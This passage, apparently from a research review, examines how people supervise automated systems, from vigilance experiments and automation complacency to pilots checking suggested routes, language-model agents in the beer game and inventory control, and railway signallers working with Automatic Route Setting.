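Another solution is to vary how obvious the signals are. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people watched pairs of small marks, 40 pairs a minute, and reported any pair whose marks were too far apart. People whose attention lapses will miss even the widest gaps, while people who become stricter about what they report will miss mainly the borderline ones. The results strongly favoured the view that people became stricter and lapsed more often. They counted against any loss of the ability to tell wide gaps from normal ones, even though the researchers had made the task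 fast and visually noisy to encourage such a loss. A conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different task.

The newer experiments weaken the case for exhaustion as the cause of the decrement. However, Klein and Feltmate warn against ruling out poorer discrimination in every kind of watch, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as a central problem after more than 75 years. The cause matters in practice because a rest may help someone whose attention has lapsed, but not necessarily someone who has learned that errors are rare.

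### Why rare errors escape

Experiments confirm that people report fewer signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The experimenters varied the share of such rows from 2% to 36%. As the share rose, people caught more of the larger disks and raised more false alarms.

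This can be a sensible response. Suppose a planner forms a suspicion score for every order. Sound orders score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The planner flags every order above some threshold. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a needless check, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

1 + ½ ln(number of sound orders / (50 × number of wrong orders))

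If 20 orders in 1,000 are wrong, the best threshold is 0.99, and the planner catches 84% of the errors. If the software improves until only 2 in 1,000 are wrong, the best threshold rises to 2.15 and the planner catches 44%, despite using the best threshold and telling good orders from bad ones just as well as before. In return, the number of flags per 1,000 orders falls from about 175 to 17. If missed errors mattered more, the planner would flag more orders and catch a larger share of the errors, but that share would still fall as errors became rarer.

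People miss more signals over time even when signals are fairly common, so rarity does not account for the whole vigilance decrement. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 participants watched a stream of images, 10%, 15% or 20% of which stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Their detection rate for these images fell clearly as the task went on.

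The same reasoning suggests why instructions help so little. A manager who tells a planner to be more careful doesn't tell the planner which orders are wrong. At most, the planner will lower the threshold for flagging an order for a while, produce many false alarms and then raise it again. Practice helps more. Participants at a 1961 symposium discussed results in which people caught more signals and raised fewer false alarms from one day to the next. But people who improve with practice can still get worse during each session. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, report that lifeguards' detection declined after as little as five minutes of continuous watching, and that experience reduced the decline but never removed it.

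Sharpe and colleagues suggest that biology may set a limit on attention that no training can overcome, though they admit this is unproven. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite studies in which the effect size for time on task often exceeded 0.70, and conclude that time alone explains most of the variation in performance. But the measure, partial eta squared, leaves out stable differences between people when a study tests the same people repeatedly, so it can be very high even if time explains much less of the total variation.

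Feedback has a better record than encouragement. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, find that feedback helps people stay vigilant, and that how much it helps depends on their cognitive ability. Feedback is harder to give at work, where planners seldom learn whether their changes were right.

### When software does the watching

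Unlike the people in Mackworth's test, who looked for the signals themselves, supervisors usually watch software that is supposed to deal with problems without them, which gives them another reason not to look. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this effect in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Their participants, who were not pilots, steered with a joystick and managed the fuel supply by hand while software monitored engine gauges and corrected faults. The software sometimes missed a fault, which the participants then had to correct. Its reliability stayed the same for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

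Gouraud and colleagues report that people who watched the gauges without automation detected over 70% of the faults. People whose software had fairly good, constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose software kept changing in reliability caught about four fifths. This difference appeared only when participants had other work to do while watching the gauges.

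The researchers called this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the consequences of its errors warrant. Eye movements give some support to their interpretation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people who missed the software's failures also looked less at the part of the screen that showed its work. Two other teams moved that part to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures. They may have looked at it without thinking about what it showed. If so, making planners open every page of a roster won't ensure that they check the roster.

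Automation bias, a related problem, means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they took that action in about two cases out of three, although the gauges contradicted it. Unlike a complacent supervisor, who may simply not have looked, someone with automation bias may have had the right information on the screen and still preferred the recommendation.

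### When is a missed failure complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to look away from each some of the time. Suppose the best policy is to look at a gauge every 30 minutes, and a fault shows on it for only 10 minutes. A person who follows this policy will miss two thirds of such faults, while someone who looks once a day may catch one by luck. An experimenter has to know how often a person should have looked before calling them complacent.

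Merritt and colleagues describe a related problem of circular reasoning. Some researchers infer complacency only when a person misses an error, and then use complacency to explain the miss. Researchers would avoid this by comparing how often people look with how often they should, but they would need to calculate the right rate.

Nasrin Bagheri and Greg Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation like Parasuraman's, and calculates which way has the lowest penalty. In their model, the best checking rate was the same whether or not the automation was reliable. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties than the others, but they improved with time. Bagheri and Jamieson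 argue that this pattern is inconsistent with complacency.

The first result is surprising because, in Sheridan's simple formula, the best interval between looks grows as errors become rarer. If errors become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the interval becomes about three times as long. The result therefore seems to depend heavily on how much weight a model gives to each look and each missed failure, and different weights might lead to a different judgment of the same participants. The second result also leaves room for doubt, because people who improved over time still checked too little at first. It does count against the common idea that people relax more and more as they come to trust a reliable system.

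Parasuraman's experiment shows that people miss more failures when the automation's reliability stays constant and they have other work to do at the same time. It does not settle whether those people were careless, a question an employer would have to answer before blaming a planner for a missed error.

### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to deal with it. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people do this with a task similar to a dispatcher's, in which students chose between routes for a car journey. An expert system helped them to different degrees, from no help to making the whole choice for them. Then it failed, and the students had to choose by themselves.

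Students who had used the system took longer to decide than those who had always chosen by hand. They also had poorer situation awareness, which is the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The loss was greatest with full automation, and it affected their understanding of the situation more than their knowledge of the basic facts. People who have been watching a task instead of doing it take over more slowly or less well, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The experiment suggests that watching is enough to cause this problem without the fading skills that Bainbridge had partly blamed, since skills can hardly fade within one laboratory session.

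Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which even professional air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. However, the controllers may have been less interested because they could not act on what they saw.

If watching weakens people's grasp of a task, more automation should help while the software works and hurt when it fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments. They compared degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the system does without the person, from gathering information to acting on it. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when the software went beyond analysing information to recommending or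 choosing actions. Dispatch software does this when it proposes new routes for late vans instead of only marking them as late.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this trade-off applies to real work, and they did not find it when they studied professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear power plant. Such operators have colleagues, procedures and years of experience, any of which might keep them from losing track of what the plant is doing.

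Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study was not a proper test because it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness badly. It may also have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off.

The reply makes it hard to conclude that professionals are safe from the trade-off, since a weak test can easily miss a real effect, but it does not show that they suffer from it. Combining 18 experiments gives a more reliable average for the kinds of people and tasks studied, but it does not show how ten years in the job would change the effect. The size of the effect for a crew controller or a signaller is therefore unknown. An effect in the same direction is plausible, and the case for it is probably strongest where the software chooses the action and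 the person has little else to keep them involved.

### Confident checks of an AI agent's work

Most of these experiments used gauges, lights or simulated aircraft. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a task closer to checking a finished plan. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code by itself. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect but passed every automatic check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

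Participants resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory automatic check, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Of the 43 failures, 34 came from tasks in which participants never produced any evidence of the defect. In five others they had the evidence but did not recognise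 it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

These misses are closer to the false stock record, except that these participants could have found the evidence without leaving the screen if they had known what to test. Long hours of watching cannot explain the misses, and the rarity of defects cannot either, because four of the six programs were defective.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower checking works, since anyone who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it. Beginners resolved about 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

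Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether an obvious failure made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that an obvious failure makes people check more closely for a short time, and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

Only six people were in the group with the correct task in between, and the researchers call the result suggestive. When the hidden defect came before the obvious one in a round, participants resolved about 39% of hidden defects. If extra care simply wore off, the six people should have returned to about this rate, but they resolved only 9%. The rate after an immediate warning was 50%, not far above 39%. Most of the difference between the groups therefore comes from the six people's low rate, which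 may be partly due to chance or harder tasks, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task. The published counts for the two groups add up to 13 resolved defects, but the paper's overall rate of 40% for the same 35 tasks implies 14.

Participants improved more clearly after they saw their results for the first three tasks. They resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. More of their checks were relevant, and they understood the results of those checks better, but they did not check more often. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, and one participant said the first-round results had suggested there might be a trap. Their confidence hardly changed, so a manager could not have used it in either round to tell which programs needed a second look.

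### From an hour's watch to a week's plan

The vigilance decrement, the best-known of these findings, may matter least to someone planning next week's rosters. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, whereas a wrong roster stays on the screen until somebody changes it. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, who reviewed the early research in 1971, concluded that detection does not decline with time when the signals stay visible. Planners can also choose when to check and when to take a break.

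Experiments with numbers give similar but less consistent results. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people four three-digit readings at a time and asked them to judge from the average whether something was wrong. Attention lapsed more often towards the end, but people also estimated the averages more precisely, which partly offset the lapses, and their detection rate changed little. Each set of readings appeared for only a second and a half, which is very different from working on a spreadsheet all afternoon. A dispatcher who watches a live map, or a signaller who has to notice a poor route before the train arrives, has a task closer to that of Mackworth's participants.

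The effect of competing work probably carries over better. A planner who checks software between phone calls and meetings is in much the same position as someone who steers an aircraft while software monitors the engines. The effect of rare errors should carry over too, and may be stronger at work. Participants in the flight simulation saw several failures within an hour, whereas a roster planner may not see a serious one for months.

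The out-of-the-loop problem changes with the time available to act. A delay of a few seconds may matter to a signaller choosing a route, but it makes no difference to a planner whose roster starts on Monday. Poor understanding is a greater danger in slow work. For example, a planner who doesn't know why the software kept two crews in reserve may release them on Friday and need them on Sunday.

Roster planners also seem likely to be highly confident in bad work, since a bad roster passes all its coded rules just as the defective programs passed their automatic checks. Programmers have the advantage of being able to run a program several times before they hand it over, whereas a planner can run a roster only once, with real crews. But an experienced planner may know which crew member always swaps the early shift, while the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* worked on unfamiliar tasks.

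Laboratory sessions are also too short to show how habits form. A participant who checks gauges for two hours knows that the experimenter probably planted some failures, while a planner who has approved a hundred good rosters in two years has no such reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

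## Experiments in which people check schedules, routes and orders

Someone who checks a route or an order can accept it, reject it or look for a better one, which often exists. In several experiments, software proposed a plan and a person decided what to do with it. People accepted some poor plans, but in one experiment they clearly improved on the software's plans. The tasks differed in length, pace and feedback, which probably explains much of the variation in results.

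### Pilots, storms and a suggested route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a simulated flight that was heading for bad weather. Each pilot worked through the same four cases with one of three versions of a planning tool, ten pilots to a version. In the first version, pilots drew every route themselves, and the software calculated the fuel and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all these functions and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

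In the third case, thunderstorms lay between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the software suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was better, but the software treated the forecast as certain and made no allowance for the chance that the storms would merge. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who received one automatically.

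Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. That means four pilots instead of one. If five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

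How the pilots searched for a route is stronger evidence. In the first case, a line of storms blocked the way and all 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the software, 18 chose the one it suggested. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose the same route, and six stayed further from the storms. Four of those ten also worked out routes on both sides of the storms, which none of the other 20 did.

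Layton and colleagues trace this difference to one step in the task. Pilots who drew a route leg by leg had to pick the next point near the storm, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. There they saw how close the shortest route came to the storm and wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who were given a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map and decided it was clear. Everyone had access to the same weather data, but the suggested route removed the step that made pilots look closely at the risky part.

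All the routes in the first case were reasonable, so the narrower search did no harm there. In the third case, the pilots who were automatically given a suggestion searched more widely than the others. Nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the storm, compared with five of those who drew their own and three of those who could ask for a suggestion. Four of the ten still flew the eastern route. Several had found the western route, seen moderate turbulence forecast near its end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They went back to the suggestion without considering what would happen if its forecast was wrong. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. An employer who checked only whether staff had considered alternatives would have missed their failure to question the forecast.

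Pilots who drew routes by hand also made poor choices. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who did so flew south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. In the third case, one pilot flew around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The pilot who chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion had picked one leg at a time and never compared complete routes. So making people do more of the planning themselves doesn't guarantee that they will notice a bad plan.

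Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan such routes as part of their daily work. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* combines the results from both groups and reports that a suggestion shown while people are still assessing the problem can change how they judge the situation and compare alternatives.

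Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from a route-planning program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. These dispatchers could ignore a suggestion and still have a plan, because Flyways proposes improvements while they are planning a route. The pilots, by contrast, had to leave their original route, and the suggestion was the only finished alternative on the screen. The acceptance rate also can't show whether the dispatchers rejected the right suggestions, because it doesn't measure how many were good.

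### When software asks too often

The pilots had about an hour and a half for four cases, but dispatchers of a live fleet may have only seconds. In 2010, Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and Christin Hart published an experiment in which one person and a scheduling program jointly directed several simulated unmanned vehicles. The program prompted the person to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised the person's workload and made the vehicles perform worse as a team.

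If a person needs 20 seconds to compare the new plan with the old one, prompts take up two thirds of their time when they come every 30 seconds and a sixth when they come every two minutes. The people who did worst often ignored the prompts and replanned when they chose, which added to their work. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and did better, so part of the difference may come from skill rather than from following the prompts.

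Remote operators of driverless vehicles may have to handle several requests at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated vehicles through road works. Between one and four vehicles requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with them all. With more vehicles, participants missed more requests and left vehicles waiting longer. They rated their workload at 9.5 on a 20-point scale with four vehicles, compared with 5.5 with one. Their guidance also got worse, with vehicles straying about 25% further from the middle of the lane when there were four.

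Participants tried giving instructions by drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points, and choosing from up to three paths that the software proposed. At the normal zoom level, each vehicle needed at least ten drawn strokes or three choices. Four vehicles would therefore need a stroke every three seconds, but a choice only every ten seconds. Participants missed the most requests when they drew paths, especially with four vehicles, and they liked choosing from proposed paths best.

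Participants chose quickly because the software had already planned the paths. The pilots in the earlier experiment looked less closely at the storm for the same reason. Colley and colleagues measured how well people kept the vehicles moving, but did not test whether they would notice a poor path among the options. Their participants were new to remote operation, and experienced operators might cope with more vehicles.

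People may also rely more on software when they are busy. In a laboratory experiment published in 2026, Clare Snyder, Samantha Keppler and Stephen Leider had participants serve simulated customers with the help of an algorithm. Participants were more willing to rely on the algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the advice was better.

Relying more on an algorithm when rushed can be sensible. If an algorithm is right 85% of the time, and a person is right 90% of the time when calm but 75% when rushed, the person should follow the algorithm on busy days and overrule it on quiet ones. But the algorithm may be less accurate on busy days. When a bridge closes, dispatchers receive more requests, which gives them more reason to follow the software's advice, but that advice is less reliable because the software's map is no longer correct.

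### Four hours with little to do

Too little work causes different problems. In a 2013 study, Cummings and other colleagues asked people to supervise a similar team of simulated vehicles for four hours. The software needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the session, which is broadly consistent with research on vigilance.

However, distraction did not predict performance well. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower and was distracted for almost a third of it. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer kept switching between the vehicles and other things, and so looked at the vehicles often enough to help the software when necessary.

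In sampling theory, the longest gap between looks can matter more than the total time spent looking. A person who looks for one minute in every five watches for only 12 minutes an hour, but never leaves a new problem unseen for more than four minutes. Someone who alternates between half an hour of watching and half an hour of other activity watches for 30 minutes an hour, but may leave a problem unseen for 30 minutes.

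Brief checks are enough when the software prompts the operator to step in or a problem is easy to see. They would work less well for an incorrect stock record, which triggers no prompt and takes several minutes to investigate.

### Forgetting what is already on order

The vehicles in these experiments responded within seconds, while stock may take weeks to arrive. The best-known experiment on such delays is the beer distribution game, which John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, players order beer from the next one up the chain and pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill. Orders and deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees how much customers order.

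In Sterman's experiment, customers bought four cases a week at first and then eight a week for the rest of the game. That single change caused large swings in the players' orders, and teams' costs were about ten times as high as necessary. Many players later said that customer demand must have gone up and down.

Sterman described the players' decisions with a simple rule:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

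Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player counts in addition to the stock on hand. The players' average β was about a third.

For example, a shop is 60 cases short, extra stock takes three weeks to arrive, and the manager tries to close the whole gap at once. A manager who counts all the stock on order will order 60 extra cases once. One who ignores the stock on order will order 60 extra cases three weeks in a row, or 180 in total. One with a β of a third, who counts a third of the stock on order, will order 60, 40 and then about 27 extra cases. That is about 127 in total, more than twice what the shop needs.

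A person with this habit could easily make good software's orders worse. For example, the software may recommend a small order because a large delivery is due on Thursday, but the manager sees a half-empty shelf and raises the order.

### Language models play the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with agents based on language models. They compared the agents' costs with those of student teams, more than 100 students in all, who had played under the same conditions. In the best arrangement, agents that shared data, had carefully written instructions and had limits on how much they could order reduced average costs by up to 80%. The researchers tried several models and arrangements, so a firm's first attempt would probably reduce costs by less than the best one did.

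Agents that used older models and shared no information had costs around ten times as high as the students'. When the researchers repeated exactly the same game, these agents' total costs varied by 13% to 46% of their average, depending on the model. Two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

Even with identical customer demand, the retailer's orders varied a little from one run to the next, the wholesaler's varied more, and the factory's varied most. The variation also grew over time, because an unusual order in one week changes the stock and unfilled orders on which every later decision depends. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, after the bullwhip effect, the established name for swings in orders that grow from shops to factories.

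Nobody checked the agents' orders in this experiment, but the results suggest the difficulties a person checking them would face. A factory planner who received an order for twice the usual amount could not tell from the order alone whether customers wanted more beer or the retailer's agent had produced an unusual number. A trial run would not show whether the software was safe, since the next run could turn out very differently. The researchers also report that asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers does not remove the instability.

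Newer models did much better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70%. Both have newer successors, so the figures for older models are weak evidence about the best software of late 2026. Average costs were 82% lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with its predecessor, but its results remained unstable.

### A formula, a language model and a person

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a person works with ordering software. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of one product at a time in a computer game. Each played up to three games, based on real clothing sales from the retailer H&M. In every period, they saw the stock, the goods on order and recent demand. They earned money on each sale and paid for unsold stock. A score of 1 would have meant meeting all demand without ever having stock left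 over, which is practically impossible.

The software included a standard formula that estimates demand from past sales, sets a stock target, orders the difference between that target and what is in stock or on its way, and caps very large orders. A language model could use the formula's recommendation, the product description and the calendar to give reasons for ordering a different amount. Each participant tried a different arrangement in each game, in random order.

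| Who decides | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Language model, with the formula's advice and a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with advice from both the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People who decided with both kinds of advice scored about 11% higher than the model alone. People also improved on the formula without the model's help. Both differences are much larger than chance would easily produce, and Baek and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the experiment. This is one of the clearer cases of a person and a machine doing better together than either did alone.

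In the arrangement closest to supervisory control, the model placed the orders and a person could send it written guidance every four periods. This scored slightly lower than the model without guidance. The gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the guidance helped. Baek and colleagues note that stronger models or better ways to give guidance could change this result. Their experiment supports having a person make each decision, which is practical for one jacket but not for the million product-warehouse pairs that Alibaba's software handles.

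The averages also don't show who benefited. Weak players may have copied the model while strong ones ignored it, which would raise the average even if nobody beat both the model's score and their own unaided score. Nobody played the same game twice, so the researchers could not compare each person's scores directly. Instead, they calculated the smallest share of people who must have benefited.

Their argument works as follows. Let a be the better of a person's score without the model and the model's own score, and let b be the person's score with the model's help. Imagine that a is at most 0.5 for 70% of people, while b is above 0.5 for 60%. These two groups add up to 130%, so at least 30% of people must belong to both, and each of them did better with help than either did alone. The same calculation works for any threshold t, and the highest result gives the bound:

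share who benefit ≥ the largest value of (share with a ≤ t) − (share with b ≤ t)

In the three games, this gave at least 60%, 30% and 36%. These figures are less reliable than they look, because each combination of game and arrangement had only about 21 players. Even if help made no difference, the largest gap between two random groups of that size would average up to about 19 percentage points. The confidence intervals exclude zero, but this is a weak test because the largest gap is almost never zero in small samples. Luck matters too, because a player who copied every recommendation would beat the model's average score about half the time. Small samples and luck cannot easily explain the result for the first game, but the other two results are much less convincing. The average gain over the better of the two separate scores was also clear only in the first game.

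### Shipments that never arrived

In some games, suppliers lost orders without telling anyone. The formula cannot detect this, so it keeps counting a lost shipment as stock on its way. Each loss therefore permanently reduces the amount the formula orders, and after enough losses it orders almost nothing.

Baek and colleagues describe such a case from a separate test of the software without people. By the tenth period, the formula counted 936 units of a strap top as on order and recommended buying none. The language model flagged that several of these shipments were more than four periods old and had never arrived. Without those 546 units, which existed only in the records, 390 were left, less than two periods' demand at about 230 units a period. The model overrode the formula and ordered 210 units.

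Across all the tests with unreliable deliveries, the formula alone scored 0.154, compared with 0.385 when the language model made the final decision. But the model did not always detect lost orders. In the third classroom game, it sometimes followed the formula's mistaken recommendations, and in the later periods participants ordered considerably more than the model recommended. Baek and colleagues conclude that people noticed losses the model had missed.

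The beer game suggests another possible explanation. People who pay too little attention to goods on order will order more than the software recommends, whether or not shipments are missing. In this experiment, that habit would have led them to the right decision even if they had not noticed the losses. The timing favours the researchers' explanation, because people ordered more mainly in the later periods, when losses had built up, whereas a habit should appear from the start. A fairer test would include games in which the same large quantity was on order and all of it arrived. People who detect losses would raise their orders only when shipments were missing.

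The model's written reasons could also mislead people. In one test, demand varied randomly around 100 units a period. After a period with demand of 145, the model's written explanation was that demand had moved to a higher level, and it forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. A person choosing between the model's recommendation and the formula's would have had to reject the one with the better explanation. When demand varied around a steady average like this, the formula did better alone than when the model could override it.

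### Why people helped with orders but accepted a poor route

The two main experiments seem to disagree because they measured different things. Layton and colleagues counted how many people accepted one particular bad plan. Baek and colleagues measured total profit, which a person can increase without catching any serious error. If a planner improves 95 sound orders by $2 each and overlooks five bad ones that lose $20 each, the review still adds $190, because the bad orders would have lost the same amount without it. Human review can therefore be worth its cost and still be poor protection against rare, expensive mistakes.

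The inventory game also gave players more chances to notice a problem than the pilots had. A player who overlooked a lost shipment in the tenth period could still notice it in the eleventh, when the stock had fallen further. The pilots made one decision about each storm and did not find out what would have happened to the flight. When players ran out of stock, the game showed them how much customers had wanted to buy, which a real shop's tills don't record.

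Players who saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations also had a useful warning whenever the two disagreed, while the pilots had a single suggestion with nothing to contradict it. Baek and colleagues did not test whether these disagreements were what helped the players. Comparing the two recommendations would not help catch errors in records that both the formula and the model use, such as a wrong pack size.

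Nobody in these experiments had to review hundreds of items. The pilots worked on one flight at a time and the players on one product, with minutes or several rounds to think. A planner who has 72 seconds for each of 400 recommendations could not examine them the way the pilots examined a route. The road works experiment was paced more like live dispatching, and performance fell noticeably with only four vehicles. The benefit that Baek and colleagues found is therefore most likely to carry over to a few valuable products that a planner has time to think about, and may not extend to routine approval of a long list.

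The players also faced no penalty for overruling the software. The game was voluntary and did not affect their grades, and nobody asked them to justify an order. About a tenth of the possible games are missing, partly because players ran out of time, so the averages underrepresent people who worked slowly. At work, a planner who wrongly changes an order may have to explain the change, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. That would make planners accept more bad recommendations than the students did. A store manager who has to face customers when a shelf is empty has the opposite incentive, and may order too much.

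## Observation of supervisors at work

Researchers have sat beside signallers in control rooms and planners in factory offices and written down what they did, to find out how they divide their attention. These workers have more to lose than players in an inventory game, who lose a little money when they trust the wrong number. They also have years of experience and can talk to colleagues nearby or telephone other people.

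### British signallers and Automatic Route Setting

Signalling centres in Britain have used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) since the late 1980s. On a normal day it can run the whole timetabled service and decide the order of late trains, while the signaller checks its choices.

ARS doesn't show which route it will set next. Say a late express and a slow freight train are approaching the same junction. If the freight train goes first, the express will crawl behind it. The signaller can't see which train ARS will send first until the new route lights up, and by then changing it may cause a delay. A signaller with doubts can set the express's route by hand before ARS acts, or stop ARS from working on that stretch of track. Either step prevents the wrong order, but the effort is wasted if ARS was going to send the express first anyway. Signallers can also switch ARS off completely, but seldom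 do except in extreme disruption.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in four centres, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS. In each of 24 sessions, a researcher sat with a signaller for 90 minutes and recorded his activity every five seconds. All the sessions ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m., so the three sessions at each workstation involved nearly the same trains.

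| Activity | Average share of time | Range | Average minutes per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% | 43 |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% | 8 |
| Looking up timetables and delays | 11% | 3–23% | 10 |
| Talking about current trains | 8% | 0.4–21% | 7 |
| Not engaged in signalling | 22% | 4–66% | 20 |

The small remainder went on watching level crossings by camera, which only one centre did.

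Interventions lasted an average of eight seconds with the trackerball, which works like a mouse, and six with the keyboard. Eight minutes of intervening therefore comes to roughly 60 interventions a session, or one every minute and a half. Not all of these corrected ARS, since signallers also used the controls to look up information and do tasks that ARS can't. Even so, they shared the work with ARS throughout the session, unlike laboratory participants who wait for software to fail.

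When signallers turned to something else at their desks, they did so for 20 seconds on average and 4 minutes 35 seconds at most. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. At a junction that needs a decision every minute or two, the longest of these gaps would cover at least two decisions.

### Sitting up and sitting back

Monitoring took up more of the signallers' time than anything else, but its intensity varied. In a pilot study, Balfe and colleagues noticed five levels. At one extreme, a signaller sat upright with a hand on the trackerball and watched one spot, waiting for the moment to act. At the other, he leaned back with his hands behind his head, and the observer couldn't tell whether he was looking at the screens at all.

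Coding five levels would have been too hard for the observer, so the main study used two. Sitting up counted as active monitoring, which took 21% of signallers' time in stretches averaging 13 seconds. Sitting back counted as passive monitoring, which took 27% in stretches averaging 27 seconds. Active monitoring was more common between interventions, while passive monitoring tended to go with time away from signalling.

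Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers sensibly save effort by concentrating when they expect to make a decision and relaxing when they don't, instead of trying to stay fully alert for a whole shift. Signallers often intervened after a period of passive monitoring, so they must have taken in some of what was on the screens. But this evidence includes only the interventions that happened, so it can't show how often a relaxed signaller should have stepped in and didn't.

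Posture is a rough guide to attention, since someone can sit up straight while thinking about something else. Two observers who coded the same behaviour agreed 80% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance was 65% of the possible maximum. That is good enough for comparing averages, but it does not show whether either observer judged the signaller's attention correctly.

### Same trains, different behaviour

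Signallers behaved very differently even when handling the same trains. At one workstation, the share of time not spent on signalling averaged 45% over three sessions, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The few sessions with larger problems did not have the most monitoring or the most interventions. Balfe and colleagues conclude that how much signallers monitor and intervene depends mainly on the individual.

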